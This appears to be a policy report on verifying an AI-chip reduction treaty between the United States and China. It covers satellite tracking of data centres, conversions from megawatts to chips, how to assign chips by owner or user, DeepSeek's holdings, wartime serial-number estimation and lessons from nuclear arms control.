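Inspectors need to know where the chips are as well as who owns them. Epoch AI's researchers find data centres through company announcements, news reports and social media, then study them in satellite images. A modern AI data centre has rows of cooling units with large fans, a line of backup generators and an electrical substation, a combination that warehouses and factories usually lack. For example, after reading that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, the researchers searched images of the area for freshly cleared land. They recognised the data centres because the buildings looked like those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

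Because diesel generators pollute the air, American data centre operators normally need a local permit that lists how many they have and how powerful they are. Operators often install enough generators to run the whole site, but the largest AI data centres increasingly have too little backup to cover their full load. Permits also describe plans, which can change.

Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had located 15% of the 20.2 million H100e, but that percentage predates the total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* described 13 large American sites with about 2.5 million H100e, when roughly 15 million had been delivered worldwide. Those sites would make up 12% of 20.2 million.

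The catalogue has grown a lot since then. By September 2026 it covered 44% of the world's AI compute across 86 sites, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and on 3 December Epoch AI put its coverage at 46%. The 90% range is 30% to 79%, so between 21% and 70% of the compute could be at sites missing from the catalogue. Researchers can link nearly four fifths of the stock to a named company, but only about half to a specific site.

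Most of the sites are in the United States, where permits are often online. One exception is Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that it had 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, which is the largest in the world. Colossus 2 had about 1.1 million H100e in the middle of the year. If it still had that many in November, Horinger had nearly 80,000, or about 4% of China's estimated stock at the end of 2025.

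SemiAnalysis also tracks data centres by satellite, but it sells its model to companies, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes. Epoch AI publishes its methods, so either government could repeat its calculations.

### From megawatts to chips

Satellite images show a data centre's cooling equipment, so analysts have to estimate its power from the cooling and then its number of chips from the power. One building at Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Epoch AI calculates from the size and number of the fans that the towers can remove 210.5 megawatts of heat. A permit lists the water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute, which standard conversions translate to a cooling capacity of about 212 megawatts.

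Some of that heat comes from power supplies and lighting. The useful figure is IT power, the most that the computing equipment can draw. Epoch AI assumes that a Google site's total power draw at its peak is 1.2 times its IT power, and that its cooling capacity is between its IT power and that total. Under these assumptions, the building's IT power is between 175 and 210 megawatts.

The last step is to divide by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and network. For an H100, the server draws 1,275 watts per chip, and Epoch AI adds 14% for other equipment, which makes 1,453 watts. CoreWeave's accounts support this figure. In 2024 it added 197,000 chips and 290 megawatts, or 1,472 watts per chip. The table uses the per-chip figures in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) to show what 100 megawatts of IT power could run:

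| Chip | Watts per chip | Physical chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1,453 | 68,800 | 68,800 |
| Nvidia GB200 (Blackwell) | 2,090 | 47,800 | 121,000 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 871 | 114,800 | 75,400 |

A building full of Blackwells has the fewest chips but the most computing power. Satellite images don't show which chips are inside, so Epoch AI usually infers the type from the chips the owner was buying a few months before the site opened.

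The power estimate has its own error. Epoch AI's analysis suggests that an estimate of IT power will be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. For an estimate of 100 megawatts, that range is 71 to 140 megawatts. If the analyst knows that the building holds Blackwells, this corresponds to 86,000 to 169,000 H100e. If the chips could equally well be H100s, the range widens to 49,000 to 169,000 H100e, more than a threefold difference.

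Errors about individual cooling systems should partly cancel over a hundred sites, but an error in the 14% allowance affects every conversion. In its model of OpenAI's chips, Epoch AI varies this allowance from 0% to 35%. If the true figure is 35%, every chip count based on 14% is 18% too high.

Confusing IT power with total facility power can cause larger errors. In its ownership methodology, Epoch AI lists the Abilene site at 590 megawatts of IT power and about 510,000 H100e in March 2026, or 864 H100e per megawatt. But that many H100e in Blackwell chips would need only about 420 megawatts. The 590 appears to be total facility power, because Epoch AI elsewhere estimates 147 megawatts of total power for each Abilene building, or 588 for four buildings. Epoch AI checked its main estimate of 781,000 H100e for CoreWeave by applying the 864 ratio to the company's 850 megawatts. The result, 734,000,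 is close to the main estimate, but partly by luck if the 590 megawatts is mislabelled.

### Why owners and users differ

An agreement to slow AI is aimed at the developers, most of which own few chips. OpenAI rents from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. In September 2026 Epoch AI published estimates of what the five largest American developers were using at the end of 2025, wherever the chips came from:

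| Developer | H100e used | 90% range | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.64 million | 0.59–0.79 million | SpaceX |

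The five add up to 6.1 million H100e, about 30% of everything sold by then. The rest had not yet been installed or ran other things, such as advertising systems, search and other companies' software. A treaty that counted only the leading developers' chips would leave out about 14 million H100e, some of which a developer could rent the next month.

The estimate for OpenAI starts from the company's disclosure that it had about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Its mix of Nvidia chips yields roughly 945 H100e per megawatt, which gives 1.8 million H100e. Epoch AI's full model, which also includes older chips, gives slightly less. Epoch AI thinks it 90% likely that OpenAI meant IT power. If OpenAI meant power for the whole facility, the total would be just over a million. A separate method, which divides OpenAI's reported spending on cloud services by typical rental prices, gives 1.64 million.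 The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, with 384,000 from power and 506,000 from spending.

The figure for Anthropic rests on weaker evidence. OpenAI, its main competitor, put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts in a memo to investors. That is about three quarters of OpenAI's capacity, yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud computing during the year. Anthropic may have paid less per chip or added most of its capacity late in the year, or the two figures may measure different things. One Amazon campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, held about 470,000 H100e, which gives the estimate some physical support.

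Google has said that about half of its AI computing serves its cloud business, but nobody outside the company knows how much of either half supports Google DeepMind's models. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned 4.98 million H100e and that 69% of them were running. It assigns 46% of those running to DeepMind, or 1.58 million. The estimate of what Google owns has a range of about 16% either way, while the range for DeepMind's use runs from 36% below the estimate to 61% above it. A quota based on who uses the chips would be closer to what the treaty is meant to control, but outsiders could check it much less accurately.

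Users can also change without any chip moving. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis with about 280,000 H100e. Under a user-based quota, that contract would have moved all 280,000 from SpaceX's account to Anthropic's. Google, the world's largest owner of AI chips, arranged to rent a similar amount from SpaceX starting in October. All three companies are American, so these deals don't change the national total, but a similar contract between companies in different countries would.

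Negotiators would also have to define "use". Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers on chips whose computing power may equal up to a quarter of that of OpenAI's fleet. OpenAI can't redirect those chips to research, and since April 2026 it has received no share of the revenue. Epoch AI leaves them out of OpenAI's total but includes the equivalent chips in Anthropic's, because Anthropic pays for them.

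### How many chips does DeepSeek have?

Epoch AI's user estimates do not yet cover Chinese developers. The best-known attempt to count one developer's chips concerns DeepSeek, whose cheap and capable models drew wide attention in January 2025. The figures given publicly ranged from about 2,000 chips to 50,000.

The low figure comes from DeepSeek, which wrote in its V3 technical report that it had trained the model on 2,048 H800s for 2.79 million chip-hours, or about 57 days. The report covers one training run and excludes earlier research and experiments, so the figure was never a count of all the company's chips. DeepSeek's parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had separately described a cluster of about 10,000 of Nvidia's older A100s.

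SemiAnalysis estimated at the end of January 2025 that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Hopper chips, the Nvidia generation that includes the H100, the H800 and the much slower H20. It thought about 10,000 were H800s and another 10,000 were H100s. If the other 30,000 were H20s, the 50,000 chips came to only 24,500 H100e, and news reports that described them as 50,000 H100s overstated DeepSeek's computing power by a factor of about two.

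The H100s were the politically sensitive chips because the United States had never allowed their sale to China. In June 2025 a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had "large volumes" of them and had tried to use shell companies in South-East Asia to get around the export controls. The official gave no number and published no evidence. Nvidia replied that, according to its own review, DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s, not H100s.

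These accounts contradict each other less than they seem to, because Nvidia described what DeepSeek had used, while the official described what it had access to. Nvidia can trace its own sales but may not know about resales, and it had a commercial interest in showing that its products had not leaked. The American government had an interest in showing that DeepSeek's success did not prove the controls useless. If Nvidia is right, and SemiAnalysis is right about everything else, DeepSeek had about 14,500 H100e instead of 24,500.

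Chinese-made chips add to the uncertainty. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* examined the documentation of the 4,000 most-downloaded models on its platform in May 2026. DeepSeek has reportedly trained models on Huawei's Ascend chips, but its published documentation does not mention them. Even DeepSeek's complete training records would give only a minimum for the number of chips it holds, because they would not cover chips it rented out, used to serve customers or left idle.

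### Chips held or rented abroad

The State Department official also said that DeepSeek was seeking remote access to American chips in South-East Asian data centres. Chinese companies had no need to hide such rentals in early 2026, when American export rules still allowed them. Epoch AI mentions ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, as a customer of Oracle's cloud, and lists two Malaysian data centres run by DayOne in its catalogue. But Epoch AI's ownership data do not record which country a chip is in, and it does not estimate how much computing power Chinese firms rent abroad.

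A treaty between the United States and China could assign each chip by its owner, its user or its location. The choice decides whose quota it falls under, if anyone's:

| Arrangement | By owner | By user | By location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese firm rents from a Malaysian company in Malaysia | Neither | China | Neither |
| Chinese firm rents from an American company in Malaysia | United States | China | Neither |
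| American firm runs its own chips in the Gulf | United States | United States | Neither |
| American firm rents out its chips in the Gulf to a local company | United States | Neither | Neither |

A rule based on location is the easiest of the three to inspect, but it misses all four arrangements and would reward both sides for moving chips abroad before the baseline count. A rule based on ownership covers the American chips in the Gulf and fits the best available data. However, some data centres already have several owners (outside investors hold part of Colossus 2, for example), and a company could sell its chips to a foreign partner and rent them back. Under a rule based on users, a firm could let its lease lapse on the day of the count and renew it a week later.

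The parties could count a chip toward a country's total if either its owner or its user came from that country. This would cover every row of the table, but chips that a Chinese firm rents from an American company would count toward both countries' totals. Double counting may be tolerable under a cap, where it only makes the limits stricter. A destruction agreement, however, requires someone to scrap the chips, and a Chinese firm can't destroy chips it only rents. If it gives up the lease, the owner can rent the same chips to someone else. Destroying chips that belong to a Malaysian or Gulf company would require that company's consent, and probably its government's.

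Even relatively small amounts of rented computing power can matter. Suppose, for illustration, that Chinese firms had rented 200,000 H100e abroad at the end of 2025, equal to 11% of the central estimate of China's own stock (1.86 million). If China destroyed 90% of its own chips but kept the leases, it would have the use of 386,000 H100e instead of 186,000.

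## What intelligence agencies can add

Researchers using public information can't tell whether China had 1.3 million or 2.9 million H100e at the end of 2025, and they can match only about half of the world's AI computing power to a particular site. Intelligence agencies have better sources for both counting chips and locating them, but their record on similar problems is mixed. Some of the best estimates during the Second World War came from a small group of analysts who studied the numbers stamped on captured tyres and tanks.

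### Sources that only governments have

A government can intercept messages, recruit people inside a rival's companies, compel its own companies to hand over records and inspect goods at its borders. Each source could improve a chip count in a different way:

| Source | What it could add | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Intercepted messages and files | Production reports, orders and inventories | They may be incomplete or deliberately misleading |
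| Human sources | The location and purpose of a secret site | A small, carefully chosen staff may not talk |
| Compelled company records | Exact sales to each customer | They may not cover resales |
| Customs and licensing data | Chips that cross a border legally | Smugglers avoid or falsify the paperwork |
| Financial records | Large payments for chips and cooling equipment | A state can disguise its own spending |
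| Better imagery | Smaller equipment and more frequent pictures | It shows only the outside of a building |

The American licences for Nvidia's H200 show how much a government can learn from routine paperwork. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) explains that sellers must document who will use the chips, including remote users. The chips must also pass through a US testing laboratory on their way from Taiwan to China, so that the US government can collect a 25% tariff. American officials should therefore be able to count every legally exported H200. But Tang and Tran warn that the rules are hard to enforce once the chips are in China, where a buyer can pass them on.

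Spending may also reveal a secret project. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, proposes that agencies look for purchases of chips, raw materials and data-centre components, and suggests they could start within a year. At the average 2024 price of $28,200, a hidden stock of 100,000 H100s would have cost $2.8 billion, excluding buildings and electricity. A private company would struggle to hide that much spending, but a government with a large secret military budget might manage it.

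A large AI project also employs many people who could reveal it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counted the contributors named in the papers on three well-known models and found 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. These lists probably leave out the people who built and maintained the data centres. A government that wanted to cheat could use a much smaller group and watch it closely, and it would need even fewer people if AI systems did more of the research.

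Researchers disagree about how much verification can rely on human sources. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* gives them only a supplementary role, though it expects whistleblowers to come forward, on the grounds that states would sign such a treaty only if many people were already worried about AI. Baker and colleagues see a larger potential role for national intelligence, listing it as one of six layers of verification that could each, in principle, verify compliance alone if fully developed. But they call its effectiveness "unclear", which is a reason not to rely on it alone.

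A government can gather intelligence without the other side's permission. Baker and colleagues suggest that smaller countries could rely on the United States and China to watch each other, since each would want to catch the other cheating. But an agency often can't show its evidence without exposing its source, so other countries may have to take its word.

### Whether agencies count chips better

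The best argument for using intelligence agencies is that a single document could settle some of the disputes among researchers. For example, a genuine production report, stolen or intercepted, would show whether SemiAnalysis or Bloomberg's sources were closer to the number of 910Cs Huawei made in 2025, and it would be better evidence than any model of Huawei's suppliers.

Smuggled chips are harder to count because no single document covers them. An agency would have to add up separate cases, much as Epoch AI did, and then guess how many it had missed. It would know of more cases than Epoch AI, so it would have less to guess. But Epoch AI's estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e, and an agency would need to narrow that range greatly to get its total for China to within 5%.

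There is little public evidence that American agencies have done so, and the officials' low public figure for Huawei's output is not encouraging. Tang and Tran asked in February 2026 whether American intelligence agencies were now best placed to make export controls credible. They treated this as an open question, so the agencies had probably not clearly taken on the job by then. The agencies' secret work may be further along.

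Software that reports a chip's location could help a good deal. Tang and Tran report that Nvidia has developed software that can indicate which country a chip is running in, apparently only for its Blackwell generation so far. Early versions of such location checks were accurate to within a few hundred miles, which is too coarse to find a building but could show that a chip sold to a company in Malaysia was running in central China. Chips that stopped reporting would also be worth investigating, although some would have failed.

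More secret information does not always produce a better estimate. *An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II* (Ruggles and Brodie, 1947) describes how secret sources and prisoners gave the Allies masses of contradictory reports on German factories. Some were accurate, but analysts could not tell which, and they could find support for almost any level of output. They usually chose whatever seemed reasonable. The accepted estimate was that Germany had made about 40,000 tanks in total, but the tanks' serial numbers implied no more than 14,000.

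An agency's count of Chinese chips could be biased in either direction. Officials who want tighter export controls have a motive to believe high estimates of smuggling, while officials defending the existing controls have a motive to believe low estimates of Huawei's output. Secrecy makes these biases harder to correct because few outsiders can check the work.

### Estimating production from serial numbers

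If a factory numbers its products in order from 1, an analyst can use a small random sample to estimate how many it has made. Suppose the analyst has seen five products and the highest number is 60. The factory must have made at least 60 products, and the analyst has not seen 55 of those numbers. The 55 unseen numbers are spread over five gaps, one directly below each observed number, so the average gap is 11. The gap above the highest observed number is probably about the same size, so the best estimate of the total is 60 + 11 = 71.

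The general formula is

N = m + m/k − 1

where N is the estimated total, m is the highest number observed and k is the number of products observed. In the example, 60 + 60/5 − 1 = 71. Statisticians call this the German tank problem.

With a sample of five products, the typical error is about 16%, and the true total could plausibly be as high as 109. The error falls quickly as the sample grows, and it hardly depends on how many products the factory has made. It is about 5% with twenty products and would be 1.1% with about 90, which is the limit calculated earlier for a 90% cut. If Huawei numbered its chips in order, an agency that saw the numbers on 90 randomly chosen chips could estimate the company's output far more accurately than any published model does.

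American analysts in London started using markings in this way in early 1943. Their first sample was about 2,000 tyres from aircraft shot down over Britain and from supply dumps in North Africa. Each tyre carried a serial number and a date, which manufacturers wrote in a two-letter code so that customers could not tell the tyre's age. Some of the codes were easy to break. Fulda, for example, used the letters of FULDA MUNSTER in order, one for each month. Continental, the largest maker, scrambled the letters of Braunschweig, and the analysts could solve its code only after collecting more markings.

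German records later allowed a check of the results:

| Output | Other Allied estimates | Estimate from markings | German records | Error of the estimate from markings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tyres per month, early 1943 | 900,000–1,200,000 | 175,500 | 186,100 | −6% |
| Tanks, June 1940 | 1,000 | 169 | 122 | +39% |
| Tanks, June 1941 | 1,550 | 244 | 271 | −10% |
| Tanks, August 1942 | 1,550 | 327 | 342 | −4% |
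| Panther tanks, February 1944 | | 270 | 276 | −2% |

The German tyre figure is an average for all of 1943, but output was fairly steady that year. The Panther estimate came from only two captured tanks. The rubber on their wheels carried mould numbers, which the analysts used to work out how many moulds existed. British manufacturers then told them how many wheels that many moulds could produce.

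These results were far better than the alternatives, but none would have met a tolerance of 1.1%. Ruggles and Brodie also compared whole-year estimates for seven kinds of equipment and found that every large error was an undercount, which is worse for arms control than an overcount.

### Why chip serial numbers may not work

The formula fails if the numbers don't run in an unbroken sequence, as the analysts found when they moved from tyres to tanks. Each manufacturer had its own blocks of tank numbers and did not always use them up. A new model also started at the next round hundred, which left gaps. The analysts estimated the size of the gaps from the last two digits of the tank numbers. For the Mark II tank, 42% of the numbers in the sample fell in the first quarter of their hundred and 10% in the last quarter, so many blocks must have stopped early. The analysts also checked the gearbox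 numbers, which ran in one or two unbroken series.

A chipmaker could defeat the method completely by drawing each serial number at random from a list much longer than its output. It would need a database to connect each number with a factory and date, but a modern manufacturer can easily keep one. German firms left their numbering largely intact because they did not realise what it revealed. The method has been public since 1947, so a company with reason to hide its output can be expected to know what its serial numbers reveal.

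An unrepresentative sample would also distort the estimate. Aircraft tyres were almost 60% of the first wartime sample but only 15% of production, because so many came from aircraft that crashed in Britain. The analysts corrected for this by treating aircraft and truck tyres separately. Chips that police seize from smugglers or that agents buy from dealers could be just as unrepresentative. Analysts would learn little from them about the newest chips if those went straight from the factory to a secret government site.

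Analysts also have to count the right object. Those who studied the V-1 flying bomb used serial numbers on its components to infer a rapid rise in production, which did not match the number of bombs the Germans were launching. The component estimates were correct, but a shortage of sheet metal had held up assembly. Similarly, Huawei had too little memory in 2025 to turn all its dies into finished chips, so an estimate based on die serial numbers would have overstated how many it produced.

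Even a perfect sequence of serial numbers gives only the number of chips a company has made, not the number in a country. For Huawei, which sells mostly in China, the two may be close. For Nvidia, officials could not tell from the highest serial number how many chips smugglers had taken to China. Sales records are more useful for that problem, because officials who find a single smuggled chip can look up its serial number and identify the first buyer, even if the numbers don't run in order.

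### Counting Soviet missiles and warheads

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty let the United States compare its view of Soviet weapons with a detailed Soviet declaration. Washington and Moscow signed the treaty in December 1987 and agreed to ban a class of land-based missiles (Congressional Research Service, *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, 2017). The most important was the Soviet SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads.

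According to Reason's *Trust But Verify*, the US Defense Department had counted 441 SS-20 launchers and 1,323 warheads. The warhead figure covers one missile per launcher, with three warheads each. But the Soviet Union eliminated 654 SS-20 missiles between 1988 and May 1991, according to Joseph Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, a history of the American inspection agency.

The launcher count may have been right, but anyone who used it as a missile count would have missed 213 missiles, or 33% of the total.

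A comparison of warheads gives a similar result. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Warheads Data Incomplete, U.S. Feels* (1987) reported that Soviet negotiators said they would eliminate more than 2,900 warheads under the treaty, compared with about 500 American warheads. American officials had expected a ratio of about four to one, or roughly 2,000 Soviet warheads, which was about 31% below the declared total.

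Both gaps probably arose because the American figures came from satellite and other intelligence on deployed missiles, while the Soviet total apparently included spares. Satellites can photograph launchers in the open, but they can't count missiles inside a storage building.

Neither gap is a fair measure of the error in the American government's best private estimate. Intelligence agencies knew that spare missiles might exist and tried to estimate production. The CIA prepared a file, *SS-20 Production Estimate* (1988), for a Senate hearing on the treaty, and still withheld at least three pages when it released the file in 2012. The file includes replies to a letter in which Senator Jesse Helms attacked the agency's competence and objectivity. An estimate of Chinese chips would probably face similar attacks in the Senate if a treaty depended on it.

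Chips in storage pose the same problem as spare missiles, and about 15% of the computing power sold by the end of 2025 was probably not yet running. If a state agreed to a 90% cut but 31% of its stock was uncounted, it would keep 38% of the stock instead of 10%. The INF Treaty was less exposed to this kind of mistake because the Soviet Union declared its spares and had to destroy them too. The Soviet Union also declared more warheads than the United States expected, which was some evidence of honesty but did not prove that the list was complete.

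The whole Soviet stockpile of nuclear warheads was harder to count. In 1993 Viktor Mikhailov, Russia's atomic energy minister, said that it had peaked at about 45,000 in 1986, some 12,000 more than Western analysts had generally believed. If he was right, they had missed about 27% of it, but Russia has never published the records behind his figure. The CIA told Congress in 1992 that Russia had about 30,000 warheads, plus or minus 5,000 (17%). That estimate does not necessarily contradict Mikhailov's figure, because the stockpile had shrunk since 1986.

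Warheads were probably harder to count than missiles because they are small and are stored in bunkers much of the time. Analysts had to infer the number of warheads from things they could observe better, such as launchers, storage sites and the production of nuclear material. Chips are small too, but running them takes a lot of electricity and cooling, which gives an agency more to look for.

The American and Soviet governments dealt with this partly by setting limits on weapons they could count. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, notes that their treaties mostly limited deployed weapons (those ready to launch) and that the earliest treaties relied largely on satellites for verification. A chip treaty could not safely ignore stored chips, because their owner could have them running within weeks.

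### The record on secret nuclear sites

Counting known objects is a different task from finding undeclared sites. Baker reports that International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors originally concentrated on declared nuclear facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Iraq came close to developing nuclear weapons despite the inspections. Governments then strengthened the system by giving inspectors more access, while national intelligence agencies supplied tips about suspicious sites.

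The stronger system has had no known major failure. This is encouraging but limited evidence. Baker points out that the strongest nuclear verification systems have faced at most a few known attempts at serious violations. A secret site that nobody found would also be missing from the record. The weapons programmes that the weaker system missed all ended or came to light before producing a weapon, so agencies had time to make up for early failures. They might have less time to catch a developer with a hidden stock of chips.

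Nuclear facilities also handle uranium and plutonium, which are fairly rare and emit radiation. But a data centre consists of ordinary-looking buildings, electrical equipment and cooling, so an agency looking for one has to distinguish it from thousands of legitimate sites.

### How small a data centre can satellites find?

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100e, are mostly detectable if nobody tries to conceal them. The main clue is a small building with a lot of cooling equipment. A data centre of this size can fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres, but it needs an array of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings with up to 18,500 square metres of floor space have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones.

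The clue disappears as the site gets smaller:

| Size of site | Approximate power | What is visible from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for the size of the building |
| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those at hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 H100e | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units |

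The 10-megawatt figure is based on a program by the researcher Joshua Clymer that identifies data centres in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. The sample contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the real limit could lie anywhere in that range. Four sites are also too few to show that satellites would always miss small data centres.

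A high detection rate is only useful if the number of false alarms is manageable. Suppose a program mistakenly flagged 1% of ordinary buildings. In a region with a million of them, it would produce 10,000 false alarms, and analysts would need other evidence to decide which flagged buildings to examine more closely.

Electricity records could narrow the search, because a data centre draws a large and nearly constant amount of power. But so do smelters, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines. American officials identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites with an estimated total capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 megawatts each. The local utility would easily notice a 10-megawatt load, but couldn't tell from the load alone what it was for. A foreign agency would also need the utility's cooperation or a secret way to get its records.

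Aircraft and drones can take much sharper pictures than satellites, but the pictures still show only the outside of a building, and a country can refuse to let them fly over it. Satellites need no permission, so Koopmanschap and Barten consider them most useful as a first filter.

The computing power implied by the 10-megawatt estimate depends on the chip. Koopmanschap and Barten allow one kilowatt for each H100, which gives 10,000 H100s. Epoch AI's figure of 1,453 watts gives about 6,900. With Blackwell chips, the same power would run about 12,100 H100e. Satellites detect cooling rather than computation, so as chips become more efficient, a site of the same visible size will be able to hold more computing power.

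### When the owner tries to hide a site

A government that broke an agreement would presumably try to hide its data centre, so Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e. They stress that there is little research on concealment and that this range is very uncertain.

They also suggest a rough ceiling of about a million H100e for the largest hidden cluster, because researchers should be able to trace all but about that many to an owner. This ceiling seems too low, because knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is, and a government could order a well-known company to move some of its chips to a secret site. The company's purchases would still be on record, so an agency might notice that the chips were missing from the company's declared data centres.

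Hiding a site also creates new risks of discovery. Baker and colleagues argue that unusual construction typically requires specialist contractors and more staff, so more people could talk. Combining several kinds of evidence also makes discovery more likely. If satellites had a 50% chance of revealing a site, and human sources and financial records each had a 30% chance, at least one would reveal it about 75% of the time if the three chances were independent. But a government that is good at keeping one kind of secret is probably good at keeping others, so the combined chance would probably be lower.

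Dividing the chips among many small sites makes each one harder to find but gives the other side more sites to find. Suppose a single site with 100,000 H100e has a 20% chance of discovery. If the state splits the chips among ten sites, the chance of the other side finding at least one stays at 20% only if the risk for each falls to about 2%. At 5% each, the overall chance rises to 40%. Finding one site would prove that the state had cheated, but the other side still wouldn't know how many more there were.

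Small sites can be useful to a developer only if it can run a single project across several of them. Baker and colleagues say that decentralised training, in which many small clusters work on one model, is becoming more successful. They conclude that this will make it less effective for inspectors to look for large buildings, but that whistleblowers and checks on where each chip goes could still work.

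### What one hidden site would mean for each country

A hidden site of a given size matters much more if China hides it than if the United States does, because China's total stock is smaller. The next table uses the central estimate of 1.86 million H100e for China and the 15.7 million held by the largest American owners, both for the end of 2025. It assumes a 90% cut and again gives the excess as a share of the intended leftover.

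| Hidden site | Share of China's stock | China's excess | Share of the American stock | American excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 0.5% | 5% | 0.06% | 0.6% |
| 100,000 H100e | 5.4% | 48% | 0.6% | 6% |

If negotiators would accept a 10% excess over the stock allowed after a 90% cut, China could hide about 21,000 H100e and the United States about 174,000 without exceeding that margin. Two hidden sites of 10,000 H100e each would nearly use up China's margin. Using up the United States' margin would take about seventeen such sites, or nearly two of 100,000 H100e each.

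American cheating might look more serious in Beijing than it does in percentage terms. After a 90% cut, China would be supposed to have 186,000 H100e left, and the declared American stock would be about 1.57 million. A hidden American site with 100,000 H100e would add only 6% to the American stock but would equal more than half of China's. It would hardly change the overall balance, however, because China would already be facing a much larger declared American stock.

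These shares fall as the stocks grow. If China's stock grew by about 80% during 2026, as production estimates and H200 approvals suggest, a site with 100,000 H100e would go from 5.4% of the total to about 3% by the end of the year. The site could still train the same models, and better algorithms could make it more capable over time. The agencies might then have to look for sites too small to distinguish from a supermarket in satellite images.

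Koopmanschap and Barten give two reasons why their estimates might understate what the agencies can do. The 10-megawatt limit comes from a single piece of public research, so more effort could find smaller sites, and agencies may have undisclosed methods. But they analyze only what is technically possible, not whether a government would let foreign inspectors follow up a suspicious image or how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

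## Why shared records may not be believed, especially in a hurry

An agency that counts a rival's chips from outside has to estimate much that the rival's companies already know. Chipmakers know how many chips they have made, and data centre owners know how many they have installed. Either government could collect its companies' records and hand them over during negotiations. The other government would have to decide whether to believe them, perhaps within a few weeks.

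### The records and who creates them

A chip leaves a trail of records on its way from the factory to a data centre:

| Record | Who creates it | What it shows | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundry lot records | TSMC, SMIC | Wafers made for each customer | The customer may be a front for someone else |
| Packaging and test logs | Packaging and testing companies | How many chips passed and failed | The company can report working chips as failures |
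| Serial-number database | Nvidia, Huawei and other chipmakers | Model, date and first buyer | Someone can put the same number on a dummy |
| Invoices and purchase orders | Chipmakers, server builders, resellers | Quantity, price and buyer | The buyer may resell the chips |
| Waybills and customs filings | Carriers and exporters | What crossed a border, and when | The sender can misdescribe the contents |
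| Receiving and installation logs | Data centre owners | Which chips are at which site | The owner can leave out a whole site |

A foundry processes wafers in batches called lots, usually of 25, and tracks each lot through the factory. These records are the most useful for a national total because nearly all advanced chips pass through a few plants. Later sales records are scattered, because each seller has invoices only for its own transactions. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, explain that some customers buy directly from Nvidia, some from server builders such as Dell, and others through a few big distributors that supply many small resellers around the world.

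American export rules also don't generally require a buyer to keep an inventory log, although data centres with a special approval must keep one and report twice a year. American officials can therefore add up the chips that exporters declared they were sending to a company, but they often can't look up how many it has today.

Avellar and Grunewald rate document checks as a weak way to verify chip locations, because companies can forge papers or hide behind obscure corporate structures. They expect the checks to work only against offenders of low to moderate sophistication. Their paper mainly covers American officials checking private companies. A treaty partner would have a harder job because a government can order every company in the country to falsify its files in the same way.

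### Reasons for distrust

China has already publicly accused Nvidia of putting backdoors in its chips. In the summer of 2025, the Chinese internet regulator questioned the company about its H20 chip. According to a news report quoted in Schneier's *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025), the regulator claimed that American experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could track their location and be shut down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. The China technology analyst Paul Triolo was sceptical of the claim, noting how little detail the regulator had given.

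The regulator may have had other motives, such as steering Chinese companies towards Huawei, but the fear of tracking had some basis. In March 2026 a committee of the US House of Representatives unanimously approved a bill to require location checks on exported AI chips, and Nvidia has been developing software for such checks. If Beijing thinks Nvidia would secretly alter its chips for the American government, it has little reason to believe a sales ledger Nvidia prepares for the same government.

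American officials have their own reasons to doubt Chinese records. When Sophgo secretly bought TSMC dies for Huawei, TSMC's records could have been right about the number of dies, but the customer's name was misleading. An analyst who trusted those records would have got the world total right but greatly underestimated Huawei's share.

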